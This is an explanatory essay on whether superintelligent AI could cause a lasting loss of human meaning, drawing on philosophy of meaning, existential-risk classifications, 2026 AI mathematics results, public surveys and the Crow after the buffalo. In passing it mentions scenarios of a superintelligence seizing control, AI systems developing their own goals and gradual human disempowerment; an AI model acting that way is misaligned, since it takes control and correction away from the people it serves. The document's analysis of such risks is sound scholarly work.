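# Loss of meaning as a catastrophic outcome of superintelligence

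## What does it mean to say that AI could destroy what gives life meaning?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that machines far cleverer than people could cause a catastrophe without killing anyone. Such machines might dismantle the work, institutions, customs and beliefs that give human lives meaning, turn them against people, or make them pointless. People could then be safe and rich but have nothing that seems worth doing. Sceptics think this is unlikely, or mild compared with extinction, and a few thinkers would welcome the change.

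In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that people build very powerful AI safely and use it well, until nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. At bedtime, a father in that world could leave his daughter to a machine nanny that is, in the summary of Arena Magazine's *a solved world*, emotionally responsive and even "flawed in all the right ways". He can still read her the story himself, but Bostrom warns, in a passage that The Independent quotes, that "you would in fact be slightly harming your child" by such "DIY parenting". The father still has his daughter and his comforts, but he can no longer think that she needs him. Exercise and learning go much the same way. Bostrom finds that many things people think they value for their own sake have a large practical component, and lose their appeal once the person doing them is no help.

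### Superintelligence and the state of AI

Superintelligence means AI that, in Bostrom's words, "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his work, calls that definition fuzzy and focuses instead on performance on specific tasks. But breadth matters most for the question of meaning. A machine that beats everyone at chess leaves most lives as they were, and the concern is that AI might change them by being better than people at nearly everything they live for.

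AI in late 2026 is strong but very uneven. On 6 October the American firm OpenAI released more than 700 papers in which one of its models had solved at least 372 long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. This conjecture about prime numbers had stood since 1859. Two independent groups checked and confirmed the 17 million lines of computer-readable proof, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Yet the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that such models could still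 "struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast".

### What meaning in life is

Meaning in life is what makes a life worth caring about to the person living it, as distinct from how pleasant it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026) illustrates the difference with Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives its user whatever experiences feel best. A life inside it could be very happy, but few people would give it as an example of a meaningful life. Most philosophers in the field also distinguish meaning from morality. Someone can add meaning to their life by making a scientific discovery or becoming an excellent dancer, and neither has much to do with virtue.

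In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007), the philosopher Susan Wolf describes staying up all night to sew a butterfly costume because her daughter wants to wear it in the next day's parade. She doesn't think the lost sleep is good for her or that duty requires it. She acts out of love, and she holds that reasons like this are what make lives meaningful. In her formula, meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", which requires a person to care about something that is really worth caring about. The 2010 book version adds that the person must be "able to do something about it or with it".

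Wolf briefly mentions a man who lives to make handwritten copies of *War and Peace*, and his case helps distinguish her account from its rivals. He loves the work and devotes himself to it, but it produces nothing of value, so on Wolf's account it gives his life little or no meaning.

Subjectivists disagree. Harry Frankfurt held that a life is meaningful just to the extent that the person cares about or loves something. On that view, the copyist's life would be as meaningful as a surgeon's. Richard Taylor reached a similar conclusion about Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever. Taylor thought that if the gods took pity and injected Sisyphus with a substance that made him love stone-rolling, his wretched existence would become a good one. Wolf replies that the new Sisyphus must be either deluded about what he is doing or too dulled to notice how futile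 it is, so the injection has harmed him in at least one respect. The usual objection to subjectivism is that it counts too many lives as meaningful (the Stanford entry cites a man who keeps exactly 3,732 hairs on his head). Some subjectivists accept this result because they can't see where a value independent of anyone's mind would come from, which is a reasonable worry.

Other philosophers tie meaning to making sense of one's life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* explains this as a matter of fit, in the way that a note has meaning within a melody and an episode has meaning within a life that has a direction. It quotes Alasdair MacIntyre, who says that people who call their lives meaningless are often complaining that they can no longer follow their own story. On this view, whether the copyist's work is meaningful depends on the rest of his life. Copying Tolstoy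 for a few years makes sense if he is learning to write a novel of his own, but probably not if he finishes the last page and starts again with no goal. Critics object that rescuing a child from a fire seems meaningful in itself, whatever story anyone tells about it afterwards.

Before the printing press, the copyist's labour would have kept books in existence. On Wolf's account, the press took away most of the worth of copying but left the copyist's love of it unchanged. The fear is that superintelligence could do the same to nearly every human activity at once. A subjectivist would answer that the press took no meaning from anyone who went on loving the work. How alarming Bostrom's world looks therefore depends a good deal on which of these views is right, and philosophers have not settled that.

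AI most threatens Wolf's condition about being able to do something. A mathematician may find that she has nothing to add to number theory, even if it is as worthwhile as ever and she loves it as much as ever. After the October release, Tasmin Chu, an early-career mathematician, said she grieved less for the answer to her favourite problem than for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on it (Daily Maverick, *Crossed Wires*, 2026).

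### Why meaning needs more than one person

Nobody supplies all of this alone. People find their lives meaningful through shared roles, practices, institutions, traditions and beliefs, or meaning-giving structures for short.

A doctor who loves healing can't make a vocation of it alone. She needs patients who trust her, colleagues whose judgement counts, and a body of knowledge to inherit and pass on. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, describes institutions as networks of conversations in which people make requests and promises and hold one another to account. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) Rousse argues that if software takes over scheduling, communication and coordination, people lose the chances to practise these skills, and the "fabric of belonging", a phrase he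 takes from David Spivak, weakens. His argument is philosophical and doesn't include measurements.

Parenthood also depends on a wider community, though it looks more private than medicine. The butterfly wings in Wolf's example matter because there is a parade, which exists because a whole community celebrates Halloween. Parents also count on there being a world for their children to grow up in. Samuel Scheffler has argued that very little meaning would remain in present lives if humanity were about to die out, though other philosophers think he overstates this.

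Religious believers depend most openly on shared structures. The sociologist Peter Berger wrote that people who look for the meaning of life often try to place it "within a sacred and cosmic frame of reference". A believer may pray alone, but scripture, liturgy and congregation came from other people, and other people keep them going. Mathematicians describe a similar dependence, although their work looks solitary from outside. Peter Scholze wrote that "mathematics can only thrive in a community of human mathematicians", in an endorsement reproduced in the blog post *End of Civilization News*.

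Structures like these can fail by fragmentation, by institutional misalignment or by destruction. In fragmentation, a shared world of meaning breaks up into private or mutually unintelligible ones. For example, an AI might give each member of a congregation a personal preacher, with doctrines and stories fitted to that member alone. The members might all be content, but they would no longer share a faith. Hyper-personalised virtual worlds would be the extreme case of fragmentation.

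Institutional misalignment occurs when an economy, culture or government keeps running but no longer produces what the people in it want or value. It can result from gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces their participation. Mathematics offers a small example. In September 2026, 24 winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the subject's most prestigious prize, complained in an open letter that AI companies were solving problems to benchmark their models. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*. A field could produce more proofs every year while its members gain less of the understanding they wanted from them.

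AI could destroy a structure that gives life meaning by ending it or by removing any reason to take part in it. The usual cause in these arguments is redundancy, meaning that no result depends on human effort because machines do everything better. Bostrom imagines one such case, a world in which parents are not needed. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, thought in October that he was living through a real one: "They have annihilated my field of research."

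### The argument and its critics

Put as a list of premises, the argument runs:

1. People draw meaning from structures that need human participation.
2. Superintelligence can replace or reshape that participation.
3. The resulting loss of meaning could be global.
4. The global loss could be lasting.
5. A lasting, global loss of meaning is a catastrophe, even if everyone survives it.

The conclusion is that superintelligence could cause a loss-of-meaning catastrophe, a lasting, civilisation-wide failure of the structures that give life meaning, while humans remain alive. Because the premises use "can" and "could", the argument supports only the possibility of such a catastrophe, not an estimate of its probability. It also allows that people could keep some kinds of participation for themselves.

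Subjectivists would naturally reject premise 1, because they think a meaningful life requires caring about things, not being needed. Some religious believers will also reject it, because they think meaning comes from fulfilling God's purpose, which no machine can make obsolete. Many mathematicians made a secular version of this argument in the summer of 2026. A reporter interviewed more than 20 of them for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, and even those who thought machines might surpass them at every mathematical task argued that this would not change why people want to do mathematics.

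Evidence from October tests the confidence expressed in those July conversations. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* reports that in an MIT survey of 268 early-career mathematicians, about 70% said their odds of staying in the field had fallen since mid-July, and 9% said they had risen. This is weaker evidence of lost meaning than it looks, because the question was about careers, and a graduate student can lose hope of a job without losing any love of the subject. The published testimonies of grief may also be unrepresentative, since they come from people who chose to write them. Still, Chu's is hard to read as a complaint about employment, because the chance to do the thinking was a large part of the point of mathematics for her.

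Premise 2, that machines can take over human participation, has drawn the most direct attack. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that machines do not replace mathematicians merely by proving theorems. Niels Abel proved that no general formula like the quadratic formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, in terms of the symmetries of the solutions, and his framework transformed algebra. Klainerman welcomes machines that do work like Abel's but sees no proof that they can do work like Galois's. He wrote in October, before the Riemann proof, and in November experts could not yet say how much new theory that proof contains, so it remains an open question whether machines can do work like Galois's. Even if they cannot, few mathematicians would be protected, because most do not do work of that kind.

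Calum Chace, reviewing *Deep Utopia*, doubts for a different reason that a "solved world" will ever arrive, because every challenge people solved in the past revealed several new ones. That may well continue, but new problems will keep people busy only if machines don't solve them first.

Whether the loss could be global (premise 3) depends on how many sources of meaning AI affects. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compared jobs' exposure to automation with survey scores for satisfaction and meaning. In 2013 data, the most automatable jobs tended to be the less meaningful ones. By 2023 that pattern had weakened or even reversed, which suggests that language models now threaten many jobs that people value. The comparison covered only paid work, not other sources of meaning such as friendship, gardening or prayer. Culture may matter too. In *AI will dissolve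 civilisation as we know it*, the philosopher John Gray predicts that AGI will be a "metaphysical shock" because it will erode people's sense of being special. He traces that sense to theistic religion and contrasts it with animist cultures, which recognise consciousness in trees, birds and even houses. If he is right, the shock would vary between cultures.

Critics of premise 4 expect people to adapt. *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician's article in Nautilus, notes that mathematicians came to prize proof above understanding only over the past century, and suggests they can revise their values again. Hindustan Times' report on the medallists' letter compares their fears with older fears about ball-point pens and calculators, which proved largely unfounded. But the comparison is weaker than it seems, because a calculator left people to decide what to calculate, and a superintelligence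 would by definition be better at that too. Each new role might last only until machines learned it.

People may reject premise 5 but accept the earlier premises. A strict hedonist, who thinks only pleasure matters, sees no catastrophe in a population that is content but has no purpose. Others would call the change progress. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) describes the idea, under the heading "The Lure Of Surrender", that humans are a transitional stage whose purpose was to develop AI, and that it would be selfish to stand in the way of more capable successors.

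### Where the idea came from

The worry dates back at least to 1930, when the economist John Maynard Keynes wondered what people would do once they had solved the problem of scarcity, and warned that mankind would be "deprived of its traditional purpose". In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of "human enfeeblement", in which people forget how to run their own civilisation and become, as quoted in Rousse's paper, "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Russell was mainly concerned with lost knowledge and autonomy, and Rousse tries to turn this into a concern about meaning.

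Soenke Ziesche and Roman Yampolskiy were the first to name the loss of meaning as a separate category of risk, in *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI*. *Ikigai* is a Japanese word for a reason or purpose to live. They coined "i-risk", short for ikigai risk, for undesirable scenarios in which humans, and possibly other minds, are "deprived of the pursuit of their individual ikigai". Another of their papers, *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, written around the launch of ChatGPT, separates the feeling that life is worth living (*ikigai kan*) from the activities that produce it (*ikigai taishō*), such as work, play, learning and teaching. AI threatens the feeling by taking over the activities. They conceded that people could still paint or compose in their spare time, but expected this to be frustrating when machines produce far better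 work in far less time. They had no figures for the harm, but suggested suicide, drug addiction and extreme social withdrawal as possible indicators.

The category has since appeared in general surveys of AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes i-risks in an optional note as cases where people are safe and materially comfortable but adrift. Some people make the same argument without using the name. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how opinions on AI risk differ, found four speakers who argued that job loss would lead to a crisis of identity that income and leisure could not fully fix.

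Ziesche and Yampolskiy defined i-risk by what happens to individuals, and someone without an ikigai would notice its absence. A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by KunYuan, the founder of an AI laboratory in Singapore, describes a loss that people might not notice, which KunYuan calls "subjecthood death". In this scenario, people still sign, approve and publish, and institutions run more smoothly than before, but AI has already framed the problems, sifted the evidence and supplied the reasons, so nobody forms a judgement or creates meaning any more.

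## How does this differ from extinction, and could it be as bad?

Everyone survives in KunYuan's scenario, as they do in Bostrom's solved world. The philosophers who made extinction a serious subject never thought it was the only disaster that bad. They group it with other existential catastrophes, meaning events or processes that permanently destroy humanity's potential, and people could live through some of these. Many people nonetheless think an outcome with survivors can't be as bad as extinction, because the living can always try again.

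### Where Bostrom and Ord would put it

Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002 and refined the definition in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. In the later version, an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. He divided the outcomes into four classes according to what happens to "technological maturity", roughly the point where a civilisation has about as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever get:

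- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there.
- Flawed realisation: humanity gets there in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects and later wrecks them for good.

A permanent loss of meaning fits best under flawed realisation. Superintelligence would probably bring technological maturity, and the flaw would be that people had enormous power and nothing they cared to use it for. The timing could change the class. It would be subsequent ruination if people lived well alongside superintelligence for centuries before their institutions decayed, or permanent stagnation if they lost interest in discovery early on and let research stop.

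Meaning played little part in the original classification of existential risks. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* sorted catastrophes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, and put Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* among the crunches, alongside resource depletion. The rulers in Huxley's novel condition and drug their citizens into contentment, and it is probably the best-known picture of people living happy but empty lives. Bostrom listed it because such a government could permanently halt technological progress, and he didn't mention the emptiness of the citizens' lives. Closer to loss of meaning is one of his whimpers, in which evolutionary competition slowly wears away humanity's potential "or even our core values". He expected this to take a long time, but thought it should weigh heavily in long-term strategy because choices made soon could start a process that nobody could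 later stop.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes three kinds of bad future humanity might get locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", meaning "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". He divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, and EA Forum's *Dystopia* gives examples. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is an enforced dystopia, which some people want and impose on the rest. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the system but nobody can leave it. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. The system continues even though every citizen hates it. In a desired dystopia, most of the inhabitants favour the system.

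A loss of meaning could take any of these forms. Firms might replace their workers only because their rivals were doing so, until nobody had a role, even though no one wanted that result. Or people might like their comfortable, aimless lives and vote to keep them. This last form is the hardest to escape because the people living in it aren't trying to leave.

Some losses of meaning don't fit any of these classes. A loss-of-meaning catastrophe has to be lasting, but it needn't be permanent. Three centuries of aimlessness would be terrible for the people who lived through them, but they wouldn't be an existential catastrophe if a revival followed. Bostrom's definition also concerns intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include machines. If artificial minds flourished while humans were idle, much of the potential he cares about might survive.

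The classification also depends on moral theory. According to the EA Forum entry, a world where everyone permanently lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries might be a dystopia under classical utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain, because so much more pleasure was possible. Under this theory, a population in purposeless bliss would be better than that world, but someone who thinks meaning matters would consider it worse.

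Even people who agree about what is valuable can disagree about what counts as losing it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys rival definitions and asks, among other things, whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). Suppose people could revive their old crafts and festivals tomorrow but almost certainly never will. They still have their potential, if potential means what they could do, but most of the expected value is gone. A loss of meaning is unusually likely to produce cases like this, because often the only thing stopping people from starting again is that they don't want to.

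Classifying losses by scale and permanence can also make some of them look small. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that genocide doesn't count as an existential risk on Bostrom's scheme, since it destroys one people and not all of humanity. The death of a single people's language and religion wouldn't count either, however complete the loss was for them. Bostrom can define his term as he likes, but a loss that falls outside the definition can still be very bad.

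### Suffering, and losses that build up slowly

Suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond everything that people and animals have endured on Earth. The usual examples involve huge numbers of artificial minds in pain. Yampolskiy told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that existential risk means everyone is dead, suffering risk means everyone wishes they were dead, and ikigai risk means people have lost their meaning.

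A loss of meaning can overlap with a catastrophe of suffering, because despair is painful. The suicide and addiction that Ziesche and Yampolskiy suggested as indicators of i-risk would involve real suffering, though probably not on an astronomical scale. But someone whose ethics gives priority to preventing suffering might see little wrong with a painless loss of meaning. The EA Forum entry makes a similar point about an extreme case from Bostrom, an advanced society of machines in which nobody is conscious. That would be a catastrophe under many moral theories, but it might not be under a suffering-focused one.

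The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh sorts AI risks by how they unfold. A decisive risk is an abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms, like manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of trust, which weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Loss of meaning would nearly always build up gradually too, as people became unnecessary in one role after another. But unlike Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, it may not end in collapse, and society could keep running smoothly throughout.

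Risk estimates can easily miss outcomes that arrive without a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of failure modes published in October, give them a separate branch. They count three endpoints as existential: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading and have no realistic way to get it back. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let E mean that at least one of the three endpoints occurs. Then

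P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

and, for the branch with a catastrophe,

P(E and C) = P(C) × (1 − Q)

where Q is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints given the catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment goes in P(E and not C), and the authors point out that nobody may drop this term without assuming that it is zero.

They offer no estimates, so the numbers here are made up for illustration. If C had a 10% chance and Q were 80%, the catastrophe branch would contribute 2% (10% × 20%). If permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe had a 5% chance, the total would be 7%, and an analyst who looked only for disasters would miss most of it.

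Loss of meaning doesn't quite fit on either branch. Sienicki and Sienicki describe humanity's condition in terms of biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency. All three could be high in a world where people elected their governments and controlled their machines but found their lives meaningless. People can also find meaning without much agency. Most medieval peasants had no influence over the direction of civilisation, but it would be odd to say that their faith and families gave them nothing to live for. Disempowerment is therefore distinct from loss of meaning, though it may well cause it.

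### What counts as human extinction

The word "extinction" is also ambiguous. In an article for Salon (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres says that humanity could undergo at least six kinds of extinction, and picks out three. Terminal extinction means that *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever. Final extinction means that it dies out and leaves no successors. Normative extinction means that it has successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity that they ought to have. If unconscious machines replaced humanity, for example, the extinction would be terminal but not final. It would also be normative for anyone who thinks successors ought to be conscious.

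People who agree that "humanity" must survive may mean different things by the word. Bostrom has used it for Earth-originating intelligent life in general. In that sense, humanity would still exist if machines took over everything, even if every biological human were idle or dead.

A loss-of-meaning catastrophe is not extinction in any of Torres's three senses, since *Homo sapiens* survives. It does resemble normative extinction, with our own descendants as the disappointing successors. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper about the term, holds that what we take humanity to mean depends on what we value about humans. Someone who most values the ability to care about a project and carry it through could conclude that humanity, in the sense worth saving, had ended while billions of people were still alive. This stretches the word too far to be useful and is rather insulting to those people,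 but it explains why some writers use the language of death for a catastrophe that kills nobody.

Torres also separates the process of Going Extinct from the resulting state of Being Extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths along the way, so nothing bad would happen if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered for it. On further-loss views, the state afterwards is bad as well, because it contains no people, science, art or jokes. Which view someone holds greatly affects how they should rank a loss of meaning. An equivalence theorist could think that a miserable, purposeless world is worse than a gentle and voluntary extinction, though much better than a massacre. A further-loss theorist has to work out how much of what extinction would remove is also missing from the purposeless world.

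The outcomes compare as follows.

| Outcome | Who survives | Can people reverse it? | Can they see it while it is under way? | Who can judge that it has happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody | No | Usually, unless it is instantaneous | Nobody, unless there are successors |
| Irreversible collapse | Some people | No, by definition | Yes | Survivors can see the collapse, but can't be sure it is permanent |
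| Suffering catastrophe | Possibly vast numbers of minds, human or not | Perhaps | Only if observers recognise the victims as conscious | The victims |
| Permanent disempowerment | Potentially everyone | No, by definition | Poorly, since people may keep their formal authority | People who try to change course and fail |
| Loss-of-meaning catastrophe | Potentially everyone | Perhaps, if they still want to | Poorly, since comfort and output may be rising | Survivors, though they may disagree or not notice |

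It is hard to establish that an outcome is permanent if anyone survives it. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a failure to recover by some date doesn't show that recovery is impossible, and that a claim of permanence needs its own evidence. Fifty bad years, for example, would not be enough to show that a loss of meaning was permanent.

It is even harder to judge how bad a loss of meaning would be, because the billions of people living through it might be poor judges of their own lives. If they said their lives were fine, they could still be mistaken on Susan Wolf's view, which holds that meaning depends partly on whether what people do is objectively worthwhile. Harry Frankfurt's view would give no grounds for calling them mistaken, as long as they cared about what they did.

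### Testing the claim that it would be as bad

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, begins by observing that billions of people will die, many of them horribly and too early, even if humanity never goes extinct. So the deaths alone can't be what sets extinction apart. The key difference seems to be that, without extinction, other people will outlive those who die.

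The best-known account of why this matters is Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), which asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In another version, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody can have babies any more, so humanity dies out without anyone dying early. Scheffler expects that most people would find much of what they now do pointless. A scientist, for example, would see little reason to start work on a cancer treatment that needs fifty more years to develop. He argues that this is because valuing something is closely tied to wanting it to last. People who value singing, scholarship or family celebrations want them to continue after they are gone, so the worth they find in their own lives depends partly on strangers who don't exist yet.

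Now suppose that the strangers do exist, in good health, for a million years, but that none of them cares to sing, study or celebrate. The cancer scientist is better off than in Scheffler's original case, because there will be patients. The composer and the rabbi are hardly better off, because they needed heirs to carry on their traditions. This is a good argument that extinction and a loss of meaning have something in common. Extinction is terrible partly because it ends everything people hoped to hand on, and a loss of meaning could end that too.

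Scheffler's argument doesn't show that a loss of meaning would be as bad as extinction, which would end the people as well as the traditions. It also relies on predictions of how people would feel in situations that nobody has been in, and some of his commentators predicted differently. Frankfurt thought that people would go on caring about things like music and friendship for their own sake, even if humanity had no future. Wolf asked why an earlier extinction should stop people from getting on with their lives, when knowing that humanity will die out eventually doesn't.

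Critics of the equal-badness claim can also say that survivors can rebuild, whereas extinction leaves nobody to do so. A generation that found its parents' lives empty could start choirs, farms or new religions. This reply is very strong if the loss of meaning is temporary. It is weaker if the loss is permanent, because rebuilding requires people who notice that something is missing, want it back and are able to act. KunYuan's people don't notice, and the inhabitants of a desired dystopia don't want anything else. Value lock-in, the permanent fixing of one set of values, would leave them unable to act even if they wanted something else.

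A related reply is that extinction ends every chance of recovery, while survival preserves even small ones. If a purposeless society had a 1% chance of recovering in any given century, its chance of recovering at some point over 10,000 years would be about 63%, compared with zero for an extinct species. This assumes constant odds, which may be too generous, since each generation would know less than the last about what had been lost. But the difference from extinction would disappear only if the odds fell quickly to almost zero.

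Contented lives have some value even without meaning. Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that if humanity lasted another 10 million years, about 500 trillion more people could live. If we assume, purely for illustration, that meaning makes up half of what is good in a typical life, losing it permanently would be as bad as losing 250 trillion whole lives. That is half the loss from extinction, but still about 30,000 times the number of people now alive. To be as bad as extinction on this way of counting, the loss of meaning would have to leave lives that were worth nothing on balance, and few people believe that about a contented life. Wolf treats meaning as one ingredient of a good life among several. To be worse than extinction, the loss would have to leave lives that were worse than nothing, and most of the harm would then come from suffering.

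Many philosophers don't count people who may never exist when they judge how bad an outcome is. For them, extinction by catastrophe is bad because it kills some eight billion people and makes many of them suffer, while a loss of meaning takes something important from people who go on living. Most people would presumably rather live without a purpose than die, so on this view extinction by catastrophe is clearly worse.

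Extinction is also less of a loss if the future wasn't going to be good, which narrows the gap between extinction and a loss of meaning. Stefan Schubert and colleagues tested people's judgments about this in 2019 with a thought experiment from Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Most participants thought the opposite, but a majority agreed with Parfit when the researchers told them that the future would otherwise be extremely good. If people in the future would have nothing to live for, much of the case for treating extinction as uniquely bad no longer holds.

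A permanent, worldwide loss of meaning could plausibly belong in the same category as extinction, but believing it would be just as bad requires an extreme view about how little a contented life is worth.

### Who expects it, and how likely do they think it is?

Published estimates of AI risk don't help much here because they tend to combine different outcomes. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next century, but that figure covers extinction, collapse and dystopia, and he gave no separate estimate for a loss of meaning.

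Surveys come closer to the subject, though they ask about milder outcomes. The fullest are from Elon University in North Carolina, whose *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* (2025) reports the views of more than 300 technology experts on how AI would affect 12 human traits by 2035. They expected mostly negative change in nine of them, including people's sense of identity and purpose. Benton Institute's *Being Human in 2035* describes the exercise as a canvassing of a select group, carried out between 27 December 2024 and 1 February 2025. Nearly 200 of the experts wrote full-length essays, most of which focused on problems. People who volunteer an essay on what AI will do to humanity may be more worried than those who don't, so the result can't be taken as the opinion of experts in general.

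The university's Imagining the Digital Future Center put similar questions to the American public, this time with a proper sample. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Methodology and topline findings* (2025) covers 1,005 US adults, whom the polling firm SSRS questioned from 17 to 20 July 2025, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Respondents had to say how a future with advanced AI was likely to affect various human traits by 2035, compared with a time when people didn't have such tools. For "self-identity, meaning, and purpose in life", the answers were:

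| Expected effect by 2035 | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| More negative change than positive | 42% |
| Fairly equal positive and negative change | 25% |
| Little to no change | 10% |
| More positive change than negative | 9% |
| Don't know | 13% |

Pessimists about meaning outnumbered optimists by more than four to one, but more people expected mainly negative change in social and emotional intelligence (55%) and in the willingness to think deeply (53%). Only two of the 12 traits had a smaller negative share than meaning. On a broader question about how AI would change "the essence of being human", just 25% expected change mostly for the worse, and 41% expected good and bad in fairly equal measure.

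The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Public fears about the impact of AI systems* concludes that the public is more pessimistic than the experts, because the public was negative about all 12 traits and the experts about nine. This may be true, but comparing a random sample of the public with a hand-picked group of experts is weak evidence for it.

None of these answers is an estimate of the probability of a loss-of-meaning catastrophe. "More negative change than positive" could mean a slight increase in boredom. The question also only covered changes up to 2035, and didn't mention superintelligence or whether the change would last.

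In 2026 the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked hundreds of experts an open question about resilience, and the resulting essays included some flat disagreement. In *Work Quake*, a chapter of the results, James Hutson of Lindenwood University divides society into three groups of about 30% each: people who are adapting to AI, people who are unsure, and people who see it as an existential threat, partly because it brings "a crisis of identity, purpose and social value". He bases this on his own research on education and work, and the groups don't add up to 100%, so the figures are best taken as rough impressions. Stephen Downes of Canada's National Research Council thinks the worry about self-worth is misplaced. "Humans adapt," he writes, and he suspects that much of the anxiety comes from educated professionals who are used to leading others and are about to lose that position. This may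 explain who writes the essays, but it fits the poll less well, because the poll was weighted to represent all American adults, most of whom don't lead anyone.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed the question in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a 20,000-word essay published on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. The essay sets out five kinds of risk, beginning with AI systems that develop their own goals and people who use AI to build weapons or seize power. It discusses human purpose briefly near the end, among the indirect effects. Amodei asks whether people will be able to find purpose and meaning in a world with powerful AI, and thinks this is largely a matter of attitude. In his view, people don't need to be the best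 in the world at something to have purpose, and can find it in stories and projects they love. He thinks society would have to stop tying self-worth to producing economic value, and accepts that it might handle the change badly, but he gives no probability for that.

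## What has happened to people who lost their work, religion or way of life?

Amodei's hope that people would find purpose in stories and projects they love is a guess about the future. But many groups have already lost the work, beliefs or customs that organised their lives, and researchers have studied what happened to them. Most of these people lost much else at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from losing meaning.

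### The Crow after the buffalo

The Crow, a Native American people of the northern Plains, lived by hunting buffalo until the herds disappeared and the US government pressed them onto a reservation in Montana in the late nineteenth century. Their chief, Plenty Coups, told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman in the late 1920s. He said that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground and they could not lift them up again. "After this nothing ..." he added. Much had happened to the Crow since then, and the philosopher Jonathan Lear asks in *Radical Hope* (2006) what the chief could have meant if he was saying something true.

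Lear's answer starts from the practice of counting coup. In battle, a Crow warrior could plant a stick in the ground to mark a line that the enemy must not cross, and he then had to hold the line or die there. Such exploits brought the highest honour. Charles Taylor explains in a 2007 review of the book for The New York Review of Books that they also had a practical purpose, because nomadic hunters had to make rival tribes recognise a boundary that moved whenever they did.

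A warrior who tried to plant his stick in battle could always fail. On the reservation he could no longer even try, because without tribal wars, planting a stick had lost its meaning. Lear illustrates the difference with a customer who orders a buffalo burger and learns that the last buffalo is dead, and a person transported to a future that has no restaurants. The customer has failed to get lunch, but the time traveller can't even order, because "ordering" no longer means anything.

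The loss reached far beyond the warriors. Girls and boys took their names from famous men's exploits, wives gained honour from their husbands' deeds, and the Sun Dance, a central religious ceremony, was a prayer for revenge. "I am trying to live a life I do not understand," one Crow woman said. Taylor thinks people in modern societies find this hard to grasp because the parts of their lives depend less on one another. If concerts vanished, a virtuoso violinist would suffer badly, but she might still have a marriage, a church and a way to earn money. He sees the decline of mining villages in Wales and West Virginia as a less drastic version of what happened to the Crow.

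The same distinction applies to redundancy. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, but people can still try to win a tournament, because tournaments still exist and still count. A mathematician would be closer to the Crow warrior's position if her colleagues stopped treating a proof by a human as an achievement at all. (The philosopher Santiago Mejia has applied Lear's argument to jobs lost to machines.)

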